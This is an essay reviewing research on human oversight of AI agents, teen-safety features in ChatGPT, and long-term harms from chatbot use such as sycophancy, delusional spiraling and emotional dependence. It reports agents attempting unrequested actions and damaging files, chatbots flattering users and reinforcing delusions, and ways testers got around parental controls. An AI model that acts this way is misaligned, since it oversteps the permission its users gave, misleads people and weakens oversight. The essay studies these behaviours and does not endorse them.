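In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rate may have risen because users became less careful, because the models made fewer bad requests, or because the most cautious users changed their settings.

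The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but it may partly reflect that people often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous. Still, a plan gives the user one substantial decision instead of a long series of small ones.

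The approval rates cover only the prompts that users still see, and many users have also reduced how many they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

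To look for actual harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects with real consequences. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

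### When requests are in plain language

People in Anthropic's experiment had to recognise a dangerous computer command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave people outside the software industry requests in everyday language. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

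One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
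|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model in the second group referred every unrequested action to the participants, yet they approved nearly half. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not improve their decisions. The whole study took about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

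The rules gave the least protection, mainly because participants avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which delayed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually agreed. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that the share blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than when participants had to decide on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Before the task, participants had said that the assistant should never take certain actions. When their rules later led the assistant to ask about one of these actions that they hadn't requested, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Even so, people in all three groups felt highly in control.

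Yan registered the analysis plan before the main data collection, but all later recruits went into the rules group, which weakened the random assignment. An analysis of only the first recruits gave a similar result. No real money or data was at risk. Approving an unrequested action was also not always a mistake. For example, 88.2% of the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome.

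These participants blocked unrequested actions far more often than Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. They read plain descriptions and saw few prompts, more than a third of which contained something questionable. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

The difference also affects how well a script can replace a user. A script that approved everything would have overstated the number of dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's experiment by only about 16%, because they approved nearly all of them. In Yan's first group, the same script would have overstated the number of unrequested actions by a factor of about 2.5. A developer could therefore approximate users fairly well with an always-approve script for some products, but would need to study people to know which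 ones.

### Checking without finding the fault

Oversight can fail in ways other than careless approval. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the supplied checks caught, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

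Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. In 65 of those 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five after 79% of the misses that had a confidence rating.

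An automated grader that counted tests and messages in a log of this activity could overestimate how carefully people were checking. How much people typed or moved the cursor did not distinguish those who found the fault from those who missed it. Those who found it spent longer on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

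Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If it holds, one success may undo the caution that follows a failure. Participants were also reviewing finished code, not approving commands, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes how little anyone knows about whether people who review code carefully also approve commands carefully.

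### How developers describe their own habits

Developers often say they read permission requests selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the last figure is probably too low. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

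Selective reading could be a sensible way to manage hundreds of requests, and 76.6% of survey respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But users have to notice that a request is risky before they can check it more carefully. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests they did not sort requests this reliably. The two groups differ, though, and the survey respondents may be unusually engaged users, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media. The survey also records what people believe they do, and Dissanayake's participants were often confident about code they had failed to check properly.

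Even a careful user may not learn enough from an approval prompt to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. Prompts usually show a command without listing the files it will change. People don't report every incident, so these counts don't measure how often approval fails, but they show that inattention is only part of the problem.

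*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review by Wang, Li and Tian, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan, and others explain why an action might be risky. Plan approval requires fewer decisions, but it can't catch a harmful step that arises only after work begins.

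Experienced users seem to supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. A count of approvals and denials would miss this supervision, and few approval prompts do not necessarily mean that nobody is watching. But an interruption can prevent harm only if it comes before the damaging command runs.

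## How much of the risk comes from the interface rather than the model?

The product around an AI model includes approval prompts, the instructions that set a chatbot's tone, its memory of past conversations, and alerts to parents about a crisis. Any of these can cause or prevent harm while the model stays the same.

### The model and the product around it

A model receives text, images or sound and generates a reply. Before a user's message reaches the model, a product such as ChatGPT adds the developer's system instructions, which users don't normally see, and may add facts stored from earlier conversations. An age check determines which protections apply, and other software scans for signs of danger. The app then displays the reply or reads it aloud, with any buttons, warnings or confidence scores its designers have chosen.

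OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, announced on 18 August 2026, shows how much a company can change outside the model. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the US non-profit's Youth AI Safety Institute, explains that ChatGPT switches on extra instructions, settings, safety classifiers and screen features for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to someone aged 13 to 17, but doesn't give them a separate model. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists 11 settings that a parent with a linked account can manage, including memory, voice and "quiet hours" when the teenager can't use the app.

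Many automated evaluations bypass the consumer product. They use the developer's application programming interface (API), through which software sends text to a model and receives its reply. The tester writes the system instructions, which may differ from those in the product. The requests also lack context the product might have, such as a teenager's account, a linked parent or memories of earlier conversations. The test can therefore overstate or understate the risk. The product might have blocked a reply that the test counts as harmful, or placed a harmless reply next to a misleading button.

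API tests are still useful because other companies build their own products on the same models and need to know how a model behaves without ChatGPT's additions. Testers can also reproduce some parts of a product, such as its system instructions if they know them, but not an alert that OpenAI's staff must review before it is sent.

The institute's test of age detection shows how a transcript can mislead. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days that mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework and other signs of being younger. In some they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, once giving the correct age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. A grader who read only those replies might have concluded that the system had recognised a child. OpenAI's age estimates also draw on how long an account has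 existed and how its owner uses it, so a longer test might have ended differently.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the five weeks before the launch and half between 25 August and 28 September. In October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay, and clinical reviewers judged much of what it wrote in crisis conversations to be sound. The worst failures were in features around those replies.

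To check the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, two with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and two with eating disorders, in sessions of under five minutes to an hour. Their messages were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

Four alerts did arrive during the institute's wider testing, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. One account triggered two before the launch, three hours and three days after its first crisis-level message. Another triggered two after the launch, within an hour of the relevant tests. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations, and that a teenager's first disclosure may therefore go unreported.

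OpenAI offered a different explanation, telling the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) quotes the company arguing that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI also said that a technical problem might have delayed messages.

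The institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its findings. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. But the institute's report doesn't give the number of accounts that had passed three hours. If alerts worked half the time, the chance of getting none would be one in eight with three eligible accounts, but one in 256 with eight. Alerts for eating disorders went live only on 10 September, so earlier sessions with those two characters could not have triggered one.

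The test therefore doesn't establish that alerts depend on past conversations. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories, but they had probably also been linked to a parent for longer. A follow-up could separate the two explanations by leaving new accounts linked for a week, using half only for homework and half for sensitive conversations, then sending the same crisis messages from every account.

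OpenAI's explanation also confirms that a parent who links the accounts because she is worried about her child that night may get no alert that night. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help pages only after the institute's review. It now warns of a delay of "up to a few hours" and says the alerts are not real-time monitoring. An API test could not have uncovered the delay, because the API has no parent account to link.

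### Homework, hotlines and pop-ups

ChatGPT's study mode is meant to guide students through a problem with hints and questions. After the launch, a pop-up often offered a "Show me the answer" button. It appeared in 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's account with study hours set by a parent, and in 90% on a 17-year-old's account using study mode. Students could also leave study mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it.

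Even a reminder meant to discourage shortcuts had no visible effect. With study mode off, ChatGPT suggested using study mode in 91% of 80 runs but then completed the homework in all of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. OpenAI says the pop-up gives teenagers a choice in how they learn, and its help page says study hours don't block access. Whether the button is a fault depends partly on what parents think they have switched on. The harm also depends on how many students press it, and a tester who presses it every time can't measure that.

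The institute's crisis-referral results concern the replies themselves. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after it, a difference of about six prompts. Hotline referrals fell further, from 33% to 23%, while encouragement to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

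It is unclear how much of this change came from teen mode. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. An outside tester can compare the July product with the September one, but only OpenAI could test the model and the settings separately. The institute also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed.

Some interruptions would not appear in an ordinary transcript, so a grader that received only the model's words would miss them. During a conversation in which a tester described four days without sleep and hearing voices, the app asked which of two responses they preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating.

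The assessment tests the product but does not measure its effects on teenagers. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers simulate how young people use AI. These tests can show that ChatGPT omits a hotline, but not how many teenagers would call one or whether a real 13-year-old would write such explicit messages.

Funding is another reason to read the institute's work with care, though it could bias the work either for or against OpenAI. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's industry funders. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, while the OpenAI Foundation shares its name and history. The institute acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, and says it keeps full editorial control. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the ratings.

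### Same answer, different display

Controlled experiments can show how people respond when the presentation changes, which the institute's tests could not. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the US eight difficult medical questions, each with a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing between two options.

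Everyone saw the same answers, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups to compare displays of the model's uncertainty. The first group saw no display, and the second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI's answer from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but people who saw it checked the answers less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. An automated grader that read only the answers would have scored all four versions the same.

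The groups that checked less were not measurably less accurate. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, with no significant differences between groups, and someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have helped people judge the answer without leaving the page, but checking may also not have helped much on such hard questions. The groups saw different numbers as well as different designs, because the word scores came from the model's internal probabilities and the other two displays used the model's stated estimates.

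Small changes in wording can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. They also cite a study in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But the major chatbots already warn that they make mistakes, and people still accept wrong answers, so the presence of a warning is poor evidence that it works.

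Explanations can make people rely more on a model's answer, whether or not it is correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

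Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers. Explanations add content as well as changing the presentation, so this isolates the effect of the interface less well than the uncertainty experiment does. But a developer can choose whether to display explanations, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would give the same score either way.

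Showing sources may not help users of every product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. Kim and colleagues mention a study in which participants rarely clicked on sources. They recommend accurate, relevant sources, but advise developers to test such features with users before release.

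### When the interface is meant to mislead

Web pages can also be designed to steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers call such designs dark patterns. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that consents to advertising. Dark patterns can steer AI agents too, such as those that shop or fill in forms for someone.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both people and agents. They built mock websites with 16 kinds of dark pattern and recruited 22 participants, without telling them what the study was about. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. For the overseen tasks, participants watched recordings of Operator and could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the rest to reject the agent's actions.

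| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| False urgency | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The average avoidance rate across the 16 designs was about 72% for people alone and 85% for people overseeing Operator. The rate was higher with Operator for ten designs, lower for two, and 100% in both conditions for four. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of 16 designs, but that count includes the four ties. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person's choice could move a rate by roughly nine points.

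Participants overseeing the agent often avoided manipulative designs without noticing them, because they tended to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item or tab the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

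The interface made oversight harder. It showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and sometimes missed an action. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

The improvement may be due as much to Operator as to the people watching it. Tang and colleagues had tested six agents without supervision and picked Operator because it avoided the most dark patterns. Skipping a recording also means giving up less than abandoning a real purchase. So the results don't show that adding a human to any agent would improve it by 13 points. They do show a limit of the automated tests in the study's first phase, which measured how often unsupervised agents fell for each design but could not have predicted that overseers would stop looking at the rest of the page.

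### Which interface faults can a script find?

A script can find an alert that never fires if it tests the whole product. It would need to create linked accounts, wait until the alerts are active, send the crisis messages and check the parent's inbox. It could repeat this after every update, with accounts of different ages and histories. Testing is harder because OpenAI's trained reviewers evaluate self-harm and eating-disorder concerns before an alert goes out. A reviewer who recognised a test might not send the alert, and thousands of simulated crises could delay help for a real teenager. A developer could avoid this delay by testing the automatic flagging separately and sending fewer cases to reviewers.

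Automated tests could reproduce many of the institute's other findings. A script could delete the "@study" prefix, or change a device's time zone, which let testers get around quiet hours. It could also show that reminders to take a break depend on the length of a single chat. Testers saw only two such reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split into several chats.

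An automated test cannot show whether parents will ignore an alert or how many families will link their accounts. Common Sense Media points out that the alerts do nothing for a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's. The alerts that did arrive did not include the time of the conversation that prompted them, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old. A teenager who knows about the alerts might also unlink the account or stop confiding in the chatbot.

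Suppose, using invented figures, that an alert fires in 90% of serious cases, parents read it in time in half of those, and 60% of the parents who read it in time do something that helps. The alert would then help in 27% of serious cases (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). Making it fire in 99% of serious cases would raise that to only about 30%. If clearer wording and a timestamp instead raised the share of parents who read it in time from 50% to 75%, the alert would help in about 40%. A script could measure how often the alert fires, but measuring how often parents read it in time and respond helpfully would require a study of families.

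Sending more alerts could even make matters worse. Psychiatrists judged that none of the institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT supplied crisis resources 27 times. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who see too many needless referrals may stop reading them, and parents could start ignoring alerts for the same reason. An automated test can count false alarms, but measuring how many it takes before people stop paying attention requires studying people.

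## Which harms appear only after weeks of use?

Several harms, including emotional reliance on a chatbot, can develop gradually even if each reply would pass a test. Someone with a mistaken theory may grow surer of it each time the chatbot agrees, and someone who has it write all their drafts may slowly get worse at noticing errors.

Harms can build up over time in two ways. The model's replies may get worse as a conversation grows longer, or the person may change over many separate conversations while the model stays the same. A developer can test for the first automatically by giving the model a long conversation and grading its next reply. To detect the second, someone has to measure people before and after weeks of use.

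### Longer conversations, weaker safeguards

A model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so its past replies influence the next one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation continues. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes OpenAI's example, in which ChatGPT could respond to a first mention of suicide with a hotline but give an unsafe reply much later in the same conversation.

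*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) has since measured this effect using real chat histories from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. They replayed each passage to a different model, as in a deployment simulation, and had it answer every user message. An automated grader then checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic affection or discouraging self-harm.

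When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories might contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, so they also adjusted for how often a behaviour had already appeared. After that adjustment, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm.

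GPT-5.4 did much better than its predecessors, though the headline comparison overstates the progress. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's, but the researchers had picked these passages because the original replies were bad. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had a rate of 32.3%, so newer models were not always safer. The grader was 77.9% accurate against human labels, so small differences between models are hard to trust.

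The test also can't show how a better reply would have affected the person, because each model's reply was graded and then discarded, and the next user message was the one the person had sent to the original chatbot.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, found that the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages was the dominant influence. Some of the conversations seem to have begun as role-play that gradually turned into sincere belief. The paper recommends testing both whether a model avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

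The risk in long conversations depends partly on whether the model corrects itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of starting to reinforce a delusion at each reply. If it never recovers, 63% of conversations will be reinforcing a delusion after 100 replies (1 − 0.99^100). If it has a 50% chance of correcting itself at each later reply, about 2% will be doing so at that point. A developer could measure the recovery rate automatically by inserting a harmful reply into a conversation and grading what the model writes next.

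### How true statements can strengthen a false belief

A chatbot can mislead someone while saying only true things. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated conversations between a flattering chatbot and a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Restricting the chatbot to true information made extreme false beliefs less common but did not eliminate them. These beliefs became more common as the chatbot became more flattering.

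Suppose a man thinks his theory is as likely to be right as wrong. Five known facts each double the odds that it is right, and five others each halve them. If he heard all ten, his estimate would stay at 50%. If a chatbot mentions only the five favourable facts, one per reply, and he assumes it chose them impartially, his odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. A grader that checked each reply for accuracy would pass all five.

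The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real cases, including one in which the user died by suicide. The chatbots encouraged users' sense of grandeur and used affectionate language, and misconceptions about AI sentience were common. Conversations with relationship themes tended to become extremely long. These logs can't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions, because people who are becoming unwell may also seek out longer conversations. The logs do give developers a list of behaviours to test for.

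### OpenAI's tests for distress and dependence

OpenAI now tests some of these behaviours automatically. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies that met the company's standard on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also claimed more than 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations.

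The share of desirable replies in conversations that suggested psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed such signs, or about 700,000 people per billion users.

These figures measure whether replies follow OpenAI's policy. A reply that encourages a lonely user to see friends can pass the dependence test whether or not the user then sees them.

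By May 2026 OpenAI was also testing for risks that emerge across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

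OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave either 40% or 10% of replies unsafe. The work also covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it leaves out reliance on the chatbot and most false beliefs.

OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes additional evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In tests like these, the tester, or a model playing the user, has to simulate how the person changes, and only studies of real people can show how people actually change.

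### Four weeks with ChatGPT, by text or voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the first large trial to follow ChatGPT users for several weeks, a joint project between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

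Participants completed questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. The season or holidays might explain both.

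The comparison between voice and text rests on firmer ground because the researchers assigned it. After adjustment for daily use, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely than those who typed, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A language model that classified the chatbot's messages would have given a different impression:

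| Version | Minutes per day | Messages showing empathy | Messages validating feelings | Emotional dependence relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | 47.4% | 15.5% | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 28.5% | 8.7% | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 42.7% | 10.7% | −0.11 |

The text version wrote the most supportive messages and reminded users most often of the value of human connection, yet its users reported the most dependence. Users of the engaging voice reported the least, although the classifier found that 14.2% of that version's messages ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% for text. An evaluator who ranked the three versions by their transcripts would probably have put text first.

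These are small differences on a dependence scale that runs from 1 to 5. The adjustment for daily use is also a problem. Voice users spent more time with the chatbot, perhaps because they enjoyed it more. If longer use increases dependence, holding time constant removes part of the effect of being given a voice chatbot. Without that adjustment, the advantage of voice over text could shrink or reverse.

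People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end of the study, even after allowing for their scores at the start. Among people who used it for longer each day, the neutral voice was also linked to less socialising and more problematic use than text. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose friend moved away in the second week might become lonelier and use ChatGPT more as a result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the study's preregistered questions, which concern the assigned modes and topics, not the effects of heavy use.

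People assigned to discuss personal topics with the chatbot were slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic (0.03), but less emotionally dependent on it (−0.06).

### Do warmer chatbots create attachment?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, with 2,028 adults in the UK, that varied the model's warmth directly. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, expressed simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK politics.

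At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to four points. Developers who train models on people's preferences in single conversations could therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot over time.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used a warm version reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

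Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health, a measure that combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over four weeks. They also found no clear effect on loneliness and social connection.

An average can hide a minority who respond badly. The researchers classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters. The classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about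 to lose access.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a separate group, who had only one conversation, suggests that discussing politics helped, not that discussing personal matters hurt. But participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups.

The same study shows how automated tests and human trials can work together. In the trial, attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, at a setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kirk and colleagues then had a language model rate the warmth of 100 existing models on 100 prompts. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, closer to that peak than to the cold end of the scale. Once a trial has linked warmth to attachment, a developer can rate a new model's warmth in minutes. But the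 link may not hold for every model, because the trial used only one, which was much smaller than the leading systems.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested agreement instead of warmth in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people in the US to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, a neutral one, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

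People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one (an effect of 0.20 standard deviations). They also became nearly as willing to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so that finding needs to be replicated.

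Flattery did not affect how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility. Dropout was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without a chatbot, but did not differ significantly between conditions.

The trial is unusually good at separating the two ways harm can build up. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not have become more flattering from week to week. Yet people felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral version. An automated test would have shown the model behaving the same way in the twelfth conversation as in the first.

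Its neutral chatbot also improves on earlier work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) included a single-session experiment with 800 people, in which the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, so any difference between the groups could come from that chatbot's criticism as much as from the other's flattery.

Letting users choose a style might not help. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to.

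### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers can't observe what daily AI users' lives would have been like without AI. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore paid 625 ChatGPT users in the US to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person, and their working time did not change significantly. The researchers found no effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Two weeks after the experiment, those who had stopped were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

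Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not companionship. Some of those who stopped using it said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. A grader would not flag a good recipe, even if the user had asked ChatGPT for it instead of phoning a relative.

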